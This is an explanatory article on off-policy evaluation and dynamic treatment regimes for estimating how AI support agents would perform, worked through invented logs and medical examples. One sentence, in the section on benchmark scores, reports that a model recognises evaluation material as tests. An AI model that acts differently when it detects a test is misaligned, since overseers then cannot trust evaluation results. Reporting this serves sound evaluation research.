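# Stochastic interventions and dynamic treatment regimes as tools for evaluating AI policies

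## Decision rules, AI agents and the question of evaluating them before use

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using data gathered under a different rule. Much of the theory comes from medicine. Doctors treat long illnesses in stages, changing the prescription as the patient responds, and no hospital can run a trial of every possible rule for changing it. Statisticians therefore worked out how to evaluate these rules from the records of patients treated in other ways, an approach that researchers later tried on sepsis. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn to choose actions over time, met the same problem in pricing systems and online recommendations. The newest candidates for off-policy evaluation are AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out a task over many steps,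 reading messages, calling software tools and acting on the results. A company would like to know how an agent's work would turn out before giving it real tasks.

### What a benchmark score leaves open

Developers mostly judge agents by benchmarks. A benchmark fixes a set of tasks, an environment with its tools, and a scoring rule. One of the best known, τ-bench, tests customer-service agents on 115 retail tasks, such as changing a pending order, and 50 airline tasks. A second language model plays the customer. The agent succeeds if the company's database ends in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain all the required information.

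A shop considering an AI agent for its support line wants to know what share of its own customers' problems the agent would solve. A score from tests with simulated customers is a different number, and it depends on the simulator. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that played the customer. The success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, put 451 people in the customer's place, with the same agent and all 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and did better with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers gave all their details at once, stayed polite and worked around the agent's mistakes. The human participants were acting out written instructions,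 so 63.6% is not a success rate for real customers either.

The error can run in either direction. Seshadri and colleagues found that on tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. The first result is weaker evidence because the researchers sorted tasks by five simulated runs each, and a task that the agent fails five times out of five can easily have a true success rate above zero.

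Scoring rules are another source of error. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had scored as failures to be successes, and a third of those it had scored as successes to be failures or only partial successes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that developers often choose test prompts because they are difficult or dangerous, so the failure rate on them is a poor guide to the failure rate in ordinary use. Models can also recognise tests. GPT-5.2 labelled material from traditional evaluations as a test almost every time, but labelled real traffic as a test only 5.4% of the time.

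Better benchmarks would shrink all of these gaps, but the shop would still need to know how its customers' outcomes would change if the agent replaced the present arrangement. A live experiment measures that directly. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the digital bank Nubank, where a new support agent raised the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human by 4.9 percentage points over its predecessor. But a live experiment can expose real customers to a bad agent, so the bank first screened candidates on simulated customers. That screening had the usual weaknesses. Real customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89.0% of conversations, compared with 22.4% for simulated customers. The simulator also invented the answers to the agent's tool calls, so the screening did not test the bank's own systems. Off-policy evaluation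 is attractive because it could use real cases to evaluate a new rule before the rule decides any of them.

### Potential outcomes, policies and value

For example, a customer writes to a shop to cancel an order that has already shipped. The current support agent looks up the order and refuses. The customer leaves, and the shop records an outcome of 0, for "not solved". Nobody can observe whether the outcome would have been 1 if the agent had offered a return label, because the customer received only the refusal.

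Statisticians write Y(a) for the outcome that would follow if the action were a. They assume that each case has one such potential outcome for every available action, but they observe only the outcome of the action taken. *Constructing Dynamic Treatment Regimes in Infinite-Horizon Settings* (2014) credits the idea to Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin for a treatment given once, and to James Robins, in 1986 and 1987, for treatments that continue over time.

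Support conversations belong to the second kind, since the agent decides again and again. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, write the history before decision t as

H_t = (X, L_1, A_1, …, A_{t−1}, L_t),

where X is the customer's request, each L is whatever new information has arrived before a decision, and each A is an action. By the third decision in the example the history might hold the request, the order record, the refusal and the customer's angry reply. A policy, π, is a rule that maps any such history to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. (The word has nothing to do here with the policies of governments.) If Y(π) is the outcome of a case in which π makes every decision from beginning to end, the value of the policy is the average of that outcome over the whole population of cases:

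V(π) = E[Y(π)].

The shop's records come from its current agent, whose rule is the logging policy. The agent the shop is considering buying follows the target policy. The average of the recorded outcomes estimates the logging policy's value. The target policy's value is harder to estimate because the records lack both replies the new agent would have given and most of the conversations it would have had. For example, an agent that begins by asking for the order number will have different conversations from one that begins with an apology. Marking where the new agent would have replied better in old conversations therefore does not give its value.

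### One object with two names

In medicine, the same kind of rule is called a dynamic treatment regime. Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, define it as a sequence of decision rules that adapt treatment to an individual's changing condition. They call a regime optimal if it would give the best average outcome if everyone in the population followed it. That average is the value V(π). A simple regime might start with drug A and add drug B after eight weeks if the symptoms have not halved. This regime is dynamic because the patient's history determines the treatment. A schedule that fixes every dose in advance is not dynamic in this sense, even if the doses change over time.

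The medical idea came from a problem in studies of factory workers. Healthier people stay in their jobs longer and so accumulate more exposure to workplace hazards, which makes the exposure look safer than it is. Because past exposure affects health and health affects later exposure, ordinary statistical adjustment for health doesn't work. Robins's 1986 paper gave a solution, the g-formula. Later work moved from estimating the effect of a given regime to searching for the best one, and *Doubly Robust Estimation of Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* traces biostatisticians' growing interest to Susan Murphy.

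The word "policy" came from the mathematics of planning. Wartime problems about reservoirs and stocks of goods had already led to methods for making a series of decisions under uncertainty. Bellman (1954) then gave the field its vocabulary: "A sequence of decisions will be called a policy". Bellman soon used the word in a sense closer to today's, for a rule that gives the best decision at each stage based on the current situation. Reinforcement learning adopted this framework but used estimates from sampled experience, so the planner no longer had to know the equations of the environment.

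Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, treats "target policy", the reinforcement learning term, and "dynamic treatment regime" as two names for the rule under study. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025), a thesis, uses the terms interchangeably. One practical difference is that reinforcement learning usually makes the action depend on a "state", a summary of the past that contains enough to predict what comes next. Rawat warns that this summary must also include whatever influenced both the earlier actions and the outcome, or a comparison of actions will be biased.

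### What counts as the treatment

A medical regime is a rule for choosing drugs, but it is less obvious what the "treatment" is for an AI agent. Published work has defined it in at least three ways, and the policy being evaluated differs with each definition.

The treatment can be the choice of model for a whole task. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) ask how well each of several models would do on average if the full population used it, so the target policy is "always use model a". The logging policy is often just users' habits, which makes the records misleading. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and then rate the result generously. In programming, the difficulty of a project may affect both which assistant the developer uses and whether its code works. In either case, a model's average rating mixes its quality with the kind of person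 or project it attracts.

The treatment can also be the model's next reply. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the older model's reply, and has an unreleased model write a new one in its place. The unreleased model is the target policy, and the model that wrote the earlier replies is the logging policy. This measures how often the unreleased model misbehaves in a single reply to conversations that its predecessor helped to shape. If it would have steered those conversations elsewhere from the start, its value could be different when it writes every reply.

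In the work of Sawarni and colleagues, the treatment is an intervention by a reviewer, either a human or a more expensive model. Each time the support agent proposes a tool call, such as cancelling an order, the reviewer can check the call first or let it run. The analysis treats the agent as a black box and as part of the environment. The policies being evaluated are rules for when to review, such as "check every proposed cancellation" or "never check anything". Under the logging policy, a coin toss determines whether each proposed call is checked.

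These are easy to confuse because one log can contain all of them. If the shop decides at random when to review its current agent, it can learn a good deal about rules for reviewing that agent. But it learns almost nothing about replacing the agent with a new model, because the new model has no runs in the log and may respond to review quite differently.

### Consistency, sequential exchangeability and overlap

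Any statistical method for estimating the value of an untried policy from existing records needs assumptions that connect what happened to what would have happened under that policy. Almost every text on the subject uses the same three assumptions, with small variations.

Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the one the same action would produce in the imagined deployment. Suppose "review" in the log means ten minutes of an experienced employee's attention, but after launch it will mean a quick look by a contractor. The recorded outcomes then no longer apply, because the same label refers to a different action. The same problem arises when a developer updates a hosted model without changing its name. Sawarni and colleagues also require that one run does not affect another, a condition that fails when two customers' agents compete for the last item in stock.

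Sequential exchangeability is the assumption that, given the history, no hidden cause of the outcome also influences the action taken. Wang and Tom list other names for it, of which "no unmeasured confounders" is perhaps the clearest. For example, suppose a supervisor listens in on calls and takes over when a customer sounds furious. If the log holds only a transcript, tone of voice is a hidden cause. It prompts the supervisor to take over and also makes a bad ending more likely, so the supervisor's interventions will look harmful. Rawat notes that even known logging probabilities do not establish exchangeability. The supervisor may take over exactly one in ten calls of a given description and still pick the angriest tenth. Deciding by coin toss does establish it, because the result doesn't depend on the customer's tone or any other hidden cause.

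Overlap, also called positivity, requires the logging policy to have sometimes taken each action that the target policy would take, in the same situations. If the current agent never refunds more than 200 euros and the new one would, the records contain nothing about what happens after larger refunds. In practice, the logging policy must have taken each action fairly often, because an action that occurs once in a hundred thousand conversations leaves too few examples to average.

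An analyst can check overlap, at least roughly, by counting. Hidden causes are by definition missing from the log, so they cannot be found this way, and consistency depends on facts about a deployment that has not happened yet. When nobody has randomised the actions, the case for an estimate therefore rests partly on argument about how the data arose.

### The case for causal methods in language-model development

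Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that developers of language models constantly face questions of this kind but rarely treat them as such. Choosing which data to train on or which model should answer a query depends on how results would change if one component of the system changed. Developers often answer these questions from logs that earlier versions of the system produced. Those logs rarely come from randomised experiments, outcomes are missing for many cases, and the scores frequently come from an automated judge with its own biases.

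Their main example is a router, a program that sends each query to one of several models to balance quality against cost. A sensible router gives the harder queries to the larger model. The larger model then fails more often, so anyone who compares average outcomes in the log may conclude that it is worse. This comparison can completely reverse the models' true ranking, as in an invented example with 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard queries.

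| Model | Easy queries | Hard queries | Solved in the log | Solved if it received every query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 900 sent, 90% solved | 100 sent, 40% solved | 85% | 65% |
| Large | 100 sent, 95% solved | 900 sent, 60% solved | 63.5% | 77.5% |

The larger model is better on both easy and hard queries, yet its overall success rate in the log is more than 20 points lower. The last column corrects this by calculating each model's success rate on easy and hard queries separately, then weighting the two equally, as they occur in the population. The correction works here because the log records difficulty and each model received some queries of each kind. Analysts would have no data on the small model's performance on hard queries if the router had sent them all to the larger model, and they couldn't separate easy queries from hard ones if the router had judged difficulty by something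 the log omits. According to Frauen and colleagues, it is an open question whether prompts and logged context contain enough information to remove the bias from real router logs.

A larger log would not help with that, because the problem is one of identification. A quantity is identified if the distribution of the data, together with stated assumptions, determines its value. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a developer who has no human ratings and relies entirely on an automated judge that favours long answers. More judged answers make the estimate more precise, but it converges on the wrong number.

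The paper sets out a research programme and does not measure how often developers already use causal methods, so "underused" is the opinion of specialists in those methods. It is a plausible one, since Sawarni and colleagues, writing later the same year, could still describe theirs as the first well-founded framework for estimating the effects of randomised interventions inside an agent's run. Frauen and colleagues warn that adding causal methods to a training objective will not by itself give a model genuine causal reasoning unless the assumptions behind identification hold. They apply the same standard to evaluation, where they consider it a strength of the causal approach that it exposes conclusions the data cannot support. They are most cautious about agents, and list the evaluation of new agent policies among the unsolved problems, because an agent's early actions change what it sees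 later, the logs cover few of the paths a new policy might take, and scoring a full run takes a lot of resources.

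## Computing the value of a new rule from data gathered under an old one

A small invented support log can illustrate off-policy evaluation. A shop's agent makes two decisions in every conversation. At the start, it either asks the customer a clarifying question or begins work at once. The customer then stays calm or becomes frustrated, and the agent either escalates to a human or finishes alone. The outcome is 1 if the customer's problem is solved and 0 otherwise.

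Under its current rule, the logging policy, the agent asks the question at random with probability 0.5. Customers who are asked become frustrated with probability 0.3, and the others with probability 0.5. The agent then randomly escalates 50% of frustrated customers and 10% of calm ones. The table shows 20,000 conversations whose counts match these probabilities exactly, so the calculations have no sampling error.

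| First action | Customer | Second action | Conversations | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked | Calm | Not escalated | 6,300 | 5,670 | 90% |
| Asked | Calm | Escalated | 700 | 644 | 92% |
| Asked | Frustrated | Not escalated | 1,500 | 450 | 30% |
| Asked | Frustrated | Escalated | 1,500 | 900 | 60% |
| Not asked | Calm | Not escalated | 4,500 | 4,050 | 90% |
| Not asked | Calm | Escalated | 500 | 460 | 92% |
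| Not asked | Frustrated | Not escalated | 2,500 | 750 | 30% |
| Not asked | Frustrated | Escalated | 2,500 | 1,500 | 60% |

The shop is considering a new rule, which is to ask every customer and then escalate only the frustrated ones. It wants to know the rule's value, which here is the share of problems solved under it.

### A variable that is both cause and effect

The table shows that escalation helps both groups, by 2 percentage points for calm customers and by 30 for frustrated ones. A manager who compared all escalated customers with all the others could wrongly conclude that it does harm. Among the customers who got the question, 70% of the 2,200 the agent escalated had their problem solved, against 78% of the 7,800 it did not. This comparison misleads because 68% of the escalated customers were frustrated, against 19% of the others. The same confounding occurs in the router's log,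 and the usual remedy is to compare customers in the same mood.

Adjusting for frustration gives the wrong answer for the clarifying question. Among calm customers whom the agent did not escalate, the success rate is 90% with or without the question, and the other three combinations of mood and escalation also show no difference. An analyst who adjusts for frustration would therefore conclude that asking is useless. But the agent solved 76.6% of problems when it asked and 67.6% when it didn't, and this difference is a real effect because a coin toss decided who got the question. Asking works by keeping customers calm, so comparing only customers in the same mood hides its benefit.

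Frustration is therefore a result of the first decision and a confounder for the second. The analyst must adjust for it when estimating the effect of escalation and must not adjust for it when estimating the effect of asking, but the new rule involves both actions.

The same structure can also make effects appear where none exist. In *Causal Inference* (2024), Miguel Hernán and James Robins describe patients with HIV who may receive treatment at two times. Before the second, doctors measure CD4 cell count, a marker of immune function, and treat patients with low counts more often. In this example the treatment has no effect on anyone, yet patients who received it both times score 13.3 points worse than patients who never received it. Among patients in the same CD4 category, the gap is still 8 points. The count depends on the first treatment and on unmeasured immune damage from the disease.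 A treated patient with a low count is likely to have worse damage than an untreated patient with a low count, so the comparison is between sicker people and healthier ones. Regression and matching have the same fault because they too compare patients with similar counts.

### The g-formula

The g-formula, from Robins's *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986), avoids both errors. For two decisions it is

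V(π) = Σ P(h_1) × π_1(a_1 | h_1) × P(l_2 | h_1, a_1) × π_2(a_2 | h_2) × E[Y | h_2, a_2],

where the sum runs over every possible course of a conversation. Here h_1 is what the agent knows at the start, and P(h_1) is how common that starting point is. The factor π_1(a_1 | h_1) is the probability that the target policy takes action a_1. Next comes the probability of the new information l_2, in this case calm or frustrated, after that action. The history h_2 combines everything so far, and π_2 gives the target policy's probability for the second action. The last factor is the average recorded outcome among cases with that history and that action. A longer task adds one more probability for new information and one more for an action at each further decision.

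If μ is the logging policy, the average outcome in the log is given by the same sum, with μ_1 and μ_2 in place of π_1 and π_2. For a fixed pair of treatments, Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, start from the distribution of the data and delete the terms for how doctors chose the treatments. The remaining terms describe how patients respond, and they should stay the same when the rule changes.

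In the shop's example every customer starts from the same position, and the new rule leaves nothing to chance. The formula reduces to two terms:

V(ask, then escalate only the frustrated) = 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.81.

Without the question, the same escalation rule has a value of 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.75. Asking is therefore worth 6 percentage points under the new rule, compared with 9 under the old one. The new rule rescues more frustrated customers, so preventing frustration matters less. (An effect like this, of one action given how later decisions will go, is called a blip effect.)

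The formula compares escalated customers only with unescalated customers who were equally frustrated, which removes the confounding. It uses the share of customers observed at each level of frustration after the question, so it still counts the benefit of asking. In the HIV example, it gives an average score of 60 both for always treating and for never treating, so the false effect disappears.

Averaging outcomes over only the conversations in which the agent happened to do what the new rule would have done gives the wrong answer. The agent solved 6,570 of these 7,800 conversations, or 84%, but the correct value is 81%. The logging policy left 90% of calm customers unescalated, as the new rule would, but escalated only half of the frustrated ones. Frustrated customers therefore make up 19% of the matching conversations, when they should make up 30%.

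### Where the assumptions enter

The calculation is valid only if consistency, sequential exchangeability and overlap hold. The derivation starts from the new rule's value, E[Y(π)], and uses each assumption for a specific purpose.

The agent tossed a coin to decide whom to ask, so the customers who got the question are a fair sample of all customers. This is exchangeability at the first decision, and it allows the analyst to write

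E[Y(π)] = E[Y(π) | asked].

Overlap matters here too, since the right-hand side would be meaningless if the agent had never asked anybody. The analyst can then split these customers by mood:

E[Y(π) | asked] = 0.7 × E[Y(π) | asked, calm] + 0.3 × E[Y(π) | asked, frustrated].

The split is arithmetic, but taking the 0.7 and 0.3 from the log requires consistency, meaning that the question must affect customers' moods after launch as it did in the records. If the new agent phrases the question more rudely, those shares will be wrong.

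The new rule would escalate the frustrated customers, but the logging policy escalated only half of them. Exchangeability at the second decision means that this half does not differ systematically from the rest:

E[Y(π) | asked, frustrated] = E[Y(π) | asked, frustrated, escalated].

Overlap guarantees that some such customers exist. For them, the agent did what the new rule would have done, so by consistency Y(π) is the logged outcome, which averages 0.60. The same reasoning gives 0.90 for the calm customers, and the overall average is 0.81.

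The log need not contain every cause of the outcome. Murphy (2003), in *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, suggests that "no unmeasured direct confounders" would be a better name for exchangeability. A hidden factor may influence which treatment people receive, provided it does so only through what the log contains. For example, the damage to the HIV patients' immune systems affects their health and their CD4 counts, but the doctors respond only to the counts and earlier treatment, so the g-formula still gives the right answer. If the doctors also based treatment on how ill a patient looked and did not record it, the formula would fail.

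### Dynamic treatment regimes

Murphy's dynamic treatment regimes have one decision rule for each time interval. The shop's new policy is a regime with two rules: "ask", whatever the request, and "escalate if frustrated, otherwise do not".

Murphy's example comes from Fast Track, an American programme to prevent behavioural problems in children. At the end of each semester a counsellor answered six questions about how well a family was coping, and the total score determined the number of home visits in the next semester. Families scoring 8 or less, the neediest, got 16 visits, those scoring 9 to 16 got 8, and those scoring 17 or more got 4. The team did not give every family the maximum because it feared that too many visits would make families dependent, stigmatise them, or drive them away.

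Naive analysis of a regime like this can mislead, because the people in the worst condition get the most treatment. *Marginal mean models for dynamic regimes* (Murphy, van der Laan and Robins, 2001) calls this planned selection and distinguishes it from the unplanned selection that arises when staff use their own judgement. An analyst can correct for planned selection because it depends on a recorded score, but unplanned selection may depend on unrecorded causes.

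Rawat simulated a simplified home-visiting programme with two decisions to see how much damage planned selection can do. Needier families got more visits. In every repeated sample of 10,000 families, regressing the final outcome on the number of visits made visits look harmful, which implied that no family should be visited. Visiting no one achieves 81% of the best possible value, while visiting every family each time achieves 94%. Applying the g-formula's logic to the same data produced a rule that achieved essentially all of the best possible value.

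### Importance weighting

The g-formula can also be applied without estimating how customers respond. The conversations that followed the new rule contain too few frustrated customers, so the analyst can give those customers more weight. The importance weight of a run is

w = [π_1(a_1 | h_1) / μ_1(a_1 | h_1)] × [π_2(a_2 | h_2) / μ_2(a_2 | h_2)],

and the estimate is the average of weight times outcome over all n runs in the log:

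V_IS = (1/n) Σ w_i Y_i.

This is called importance sampling. The new rule always asks, while the logging policy asked with probability 0.5, so the first ratio is 2 for everyone who got the question. A calm customer whom the agent did not escalate has a second ratio of 1/0.9, for a total weight of 2.22. A frustrated customer whom it escalated has a second ratio of 1/0.5, for a total weight of 4. Every other run departs from the new rule at some point and gets a weight of 0. The result is

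V_IS = (5,670 × 2.22 + 900 × 4) / 20,000 = 0.81.

After weighting, the 6,300 calm customers count as 14,000 and the 1,500 frustrated ones as 6,000. Together they represent 20,000 customers who all got the question, and 30% of them are frustrated, which is the correct share.

The method requires the logging policy's probabilities but no model of customers. Given those probabilities, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many possible logs, but any single estimate can be far off. In the shop's example, one solved problem can count as four. Each additional decision multiplies the weight by another ratio, so long tasks can produce enormous weights.

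Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe two common refinements. One applies when the outcome arrives in parts, such as a cost for every message. A decision cannot change costs that came before it, so each part needs only the ratios up to its own time. The other refinement is weighted importance sampling, which divides by the total weight instead of the number of runs:

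V_WIS = Σ w_i Y_i / Σ w_i.

An estimated success rate then can't exceed 100%, as it can with the unweighted version when the log is small. However, the estimate is somewhat biased. If only one run in the log follows the new rule, its weight cancels out and the estimate is just that run's outcome. On average this gives 0.84, the same wrong answer as the shortcut above. The bias disappears as the log grows.

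The weighted version can be considerably more precise. With 20,000 logged conversations, the standard error, the typical size of chance errors, is about 0.9 percentage points for plain importance sampling and 0.5 for the weighted version. If the shop used the new rule on 20,000 customers, the standard error would be 0.3. Plain importance sampling on the log is therefore about as precise as a direct trial with 2,100 customers.

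### Modelling the outcome

The alternative is to estimate how customers respond and then calculate what the new rule would achieve. Analysts do this backwards, starting from the last decision. Let Q_2(h_2, a_2) be the average outcome after history h_2 and action a_2. The value of reaching history h_2 and then following the target policy is

V_2(h_2) = Σ π_2(a | h_2) × Q_2(h_2, a),

with the sum over the possible actions a. This value then serves as the outcome for the decision before:

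Q_1(h_1, a_1) = E[V_2(H_2) | h_1, a_1].

The target policy's value is the average of Q_1 over its first action and over the starting histories. In the shop example, V_2 is 0.90 for a calm customer and 0.60 for a frustrated one. Averaging these values over the moods that follow the first action gives Q_1(ask) = 0.81, compared with 0.75 for not asking.

A table of averages is enough here because there are only eight kinds of conversation, but the number grows quickly with more decisions. *Causal Inference* points out that a yes-or-no treatment in each of 100 months gives 2^100 possible schedules, far more than the number of people in any study. Analysts therefore fit a regression or another statistical model for Q_2, use it to calculate V_2 for each run, and fit a second model to predict those values from the earlier history. In reinforcement learning this procedure is called fitted Q-evaluation.

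Its estimates usually vary less than those from importance sampling, but they depend on the fitted models being right. Jiang and Li object that the resulting bias is generally hard to measure from the data. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014) observe in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that analysts usually fit the model without regard to the target policy. The model may therefore be accurate for the actions the logging policy favoured and poor for those the new policy would take. Robins found a version of this problem called the "null paradox", in which models fitted for the g-formula can show an effect of a treatment that has none. Richardson and Rotnitzky report that this led Robins to develop other methods.

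The same procedure can find the best rule if the analyst takes the action with the highest Q at each step instead of averaging over the target policy's actions. For the shop, the best rule is to ask everyone and escalate everyone, which has a value of 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.824. This rule sends all customers to a human, instead of 30% of them, to solve another 1.4% of problems. It ranks highest because the outcome ignores the cost of the human's time.

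### Doubly robust estimation

The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. It starts from the outcome model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct the prediction's errors. For a single decision with history h, Dudík and colleagues write it in a form equivalent to

V_DR = (1/n) Σ [V(h_i) + w_i × (Y_i − Q(h_i, a_i))],

where Q is the fitted outcome model and V(h) is its average over the target policy's actions. The term in round brackets is the amount by which the model missed the recorded outcome.

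Jiang and Li extended the method to a sequence of decisions by applying the same correction at each step. Set D_3 equal to the recorded outcome Y. Then, working backwards through decisions t = 2 and t = 1, calculate

D_t = V_t(H_t) + ρ_t × (D_{t+1} − Q_t(H_t, A_t)),

where ρ_t is the ratio π_t/μ_t for the action the agent took at that step. The average of D_1 over all runs is the estimate. If the outcome model predicts 0 for everything, the formula becomes ordinary importance sampling.

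Suppose the shop analyst's outcome model wrongly predicts a success rate of 0.80 instead of 0.60 for frustrated customers who are escalated. Using the model alone, the estimated value of the new rule is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.87. In the log, these customers' success rate is 0.20 lower than predicted, and after weighting they make up 30% of the population. The correction is therefore 0.3 × (−0.20) = −0.06, which brings the estimate back to 0.81.

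Now suppose the model is right and the logging probabilities are wrong. The analyst believes the agent escalated 25% of frustrated customers, when it escalated 50%. Importance sampling then gives the escalated customers in that group twice the correct weight and produces 0.99. The doubly robust estimate stays at 0.81, because a correct model's errors average zero and still do after being multiplied by the wrong weight.

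| Analyst's mistake | Outcome model alone | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Outcome model | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Logging probability | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

The last row shows the limit of the protection. Dudík and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, the bias is the average over the target policy's actions of

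(1 − μ/μ̂) × (Q̂ − Q),

where the hats mark the analyst's estimates. Because the two errors multiply, the bias is zero if either one is zero, and it is small if both are small. For the frustrated customers it is (1 − 0.50/0.25) × 0.20 = −0.20, and since they are 30% of the population, the total is −0.06. Had the analyst put the logging probability at 45%, a more likely kind of mistake, the estimate would have been 0.803 even with the faulty model.

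This tolerance is for mistakes in the two fitted models only. A hidden cause of both escalation and success could bias all three estimates.

When the software records its own probabilities, protection against errors in them is unnecessary, and the main benefit of a doubly robust estimate is precision. In the shop's log, such an estimate with a good outcome model has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, roughly half that of plain importance sampling and similar to that of the weighted version. Dudík and colleagues warn that perfect records of these probabilities are rare in complex systems such as web search.

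Jiang and Li also caution that analysts must split the data, so that they don't fit the outcome model to the same runs the estimator uses to correct it. They add that even a perfect outcome model leaves the variation that comes from unpredictable customers. They prove that when the whole history may matter, as in a conversation, no unbiased estimator can have less variation than this without stronger assumptions.

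### Trials that randomise every decision

The best data for all these methods come from a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, which assigns treatment at random at every decision point. The assignment probabilities may depend on what has happened so far, as long as the researchers know and record them. Murphy (2005), in *An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies*, advocates this design for developing treatment rules. The shop's log is such a trial if a random number generator made each decision. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, Robins saw the two-stage version as five trials in one. For the shop, one trial compares asking the question with not asking it. The other four compare escalating with not escalating, one for each combination of customer mood (calm or frustrated) and whether the question was asked.

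The design secures exchangeability and provides overlap for every action the researchers include, so one trial can evaluate many rules. The shop's log gives a value for each of the eight fixed rules that specify whether to ask and, for each mood, whether to escalate. A standard A/B test would measure only the two rules it compared.

Testing first treatments in one trial and second treatments in another can fail, though it may seem simpler. Murphy shows why with an invented example about alcohol dependence. Patients begin with either medication or cognitive behavioural therapy. Those who keep drinking heavily then either switch to the other treatment or get a more intensive combination. The outcome is the percentage of days without alcohol.

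| First treatment | Heavy drinkers who switch | Heavy drinkers who get the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 17.5% | 20% |
| Therapy | 15.8% | 13.3% |

The combination is better after medication and worse after therapy, although the first treatment does not change how any individual responds to the second. The results differ because the two first treatments leave different kinds of patients still drinking. Patients with orderly lives mostly respond to therapy, so most of those still drinking after it have chaotic lives and do poorly on the demanding combination. A trial of second treatments only among patients who had started on medication would therefore lead to the wrong choice for patients who had started on therapy.

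This difficulty does not arise in the shop's figures because escalation is assumed to work equally well with or without the clarifying question. In a real log, customers who are still frustrated after a helpful question might be the hardest to satisfy. The shop would then need data on how well escalation works for those customers in particular.

A randomised trial may not randomise the decision being studied. STAR*D, a depression trial with 4,041 patients, is one of Murphy's examples of the design. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues, 2014) uses the trial's data to study whether patients should switch drugs or add a second one when the current drug fails. Rawat points out that patients had a say in that choice, and that the trial randomised specific treatments only within their stated preferences. The comparison of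 switching with adding is therefore observational.

Sample size is the other difficulty, since fewer people reach the later decisions. Rawat describes an analysis of a trial that gave children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder either low-dose medication or behavioural treatment. If the first treatment failed, the trial randomised them again, either to more of the same or to a combination of the two. The analysis covered 138 children, of whom 81 reached the second randomisation. It produced a recommendation for every child, but the data clearly supported only the advice to combine treatments for children who had not kept to the first. Murphy regards these trials as a way to develop a rule, which researchers should then compare with standard treatment in a separate trial.

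## Stochastic and soft interventions, which change the probabilities of actions

The rules that the shop has compared so far determine exactly what the agent does, such as asking every customer the clarifying question or escalating every frustrated one. But a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one at random, so an agent built on it may escalate one angry customer and merely apologise to the next. Engineers also tend to change agents in small steps. They reword a prompt so that the agent escalates slightly more often, have staff check 40% of tool calls instead of 50%, or send a small share of customers to a new version first. Statisticians call these changes stochastic interventions because they alter the probabilities of actions without determining which action any one customer will get.

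### Fixing the action, the rule or the probabilities

*Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with the example of people on probation, some of whom attend talk therapy or similar services. The usual causal analysis fixes everyone's action and compares re-arrests if everybody attended with re-arrests if nobody did. Neither situation is realistic, because some people must attend as a condition of their probation and others would hardly ever go.

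A researcher can instead fix a rule, such as "everyone who might go either way attends, and the rest carry on as before". This is more realistic, but it still assumes that somebody can make people attend. A city can use a stochastic intervention, such as paying for public transport, which makes attendance more likely but leaves the decision to each person.

Fixed actions and fixed rules are special cases in which every probability is 0 or 1. The g-formula already contains the target policy's probability for each action, so it needs no change. The work described below adds target policies defined relative to the logging policy, such as "what the agent does now, but with more escalation".

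### Multiplying the odds of an action

The best-known intervention of this kind comes from Kennedy (2018), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*. It applies to yes-or-no actions and multiplies their odds by a number δ that the analyst chooses. (The odds are the probability that the action happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) If the logging policy takes the action with probability p(h) after history h, the new probability is

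q(h) = δ × p(h) / (δ × p(h) + 1 − p(h)).

With δ = 1.5, a probability of 50% becomes 60%, 25% becomes 33%, and 5% becomes 7.3%. A δ below 1 makes the action rarer, and δ = 1 changes nothing. Probabilities of exactly 0% and 100% stay the same for every δ.

An intervention that multiplies the odds of an action by δ can be implemented directly in a language model. The model gives each token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities, so adding the logarithm of δ to one token's score multiplies that token's odds by δ. If a single token determines whether the agent escalates, and the agent samples directly from the model's probabilities, an engineer can double the odds of escalation by adding 0.69 to that token's score.

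Kennedy's main result is that the value of the new policy is identified without an overlap assumption. For a single decision, the g-formula gives

V(δ) = E[q(H) × Q(H, 1) + (1 − q(H)) × Q(H, 0)],

where Q(H, 1) is the average recorded outcome when the agent took the action and Q(H, 0) the average when it did not. Suppose the agent never makes large refunds to new customers, so the log cannot supply Q(H, 1) for them. But p(H) is 0 for these customers, so q(H) is 0 too, and the formula multiplies the missing number by zero. If the agent always takes some action, the same thing happens to Q(H, 0). Kennedy proves that consistency and sequential exchangeability are enough for any number of decisions, as long as δ is neither zero nor infinite.

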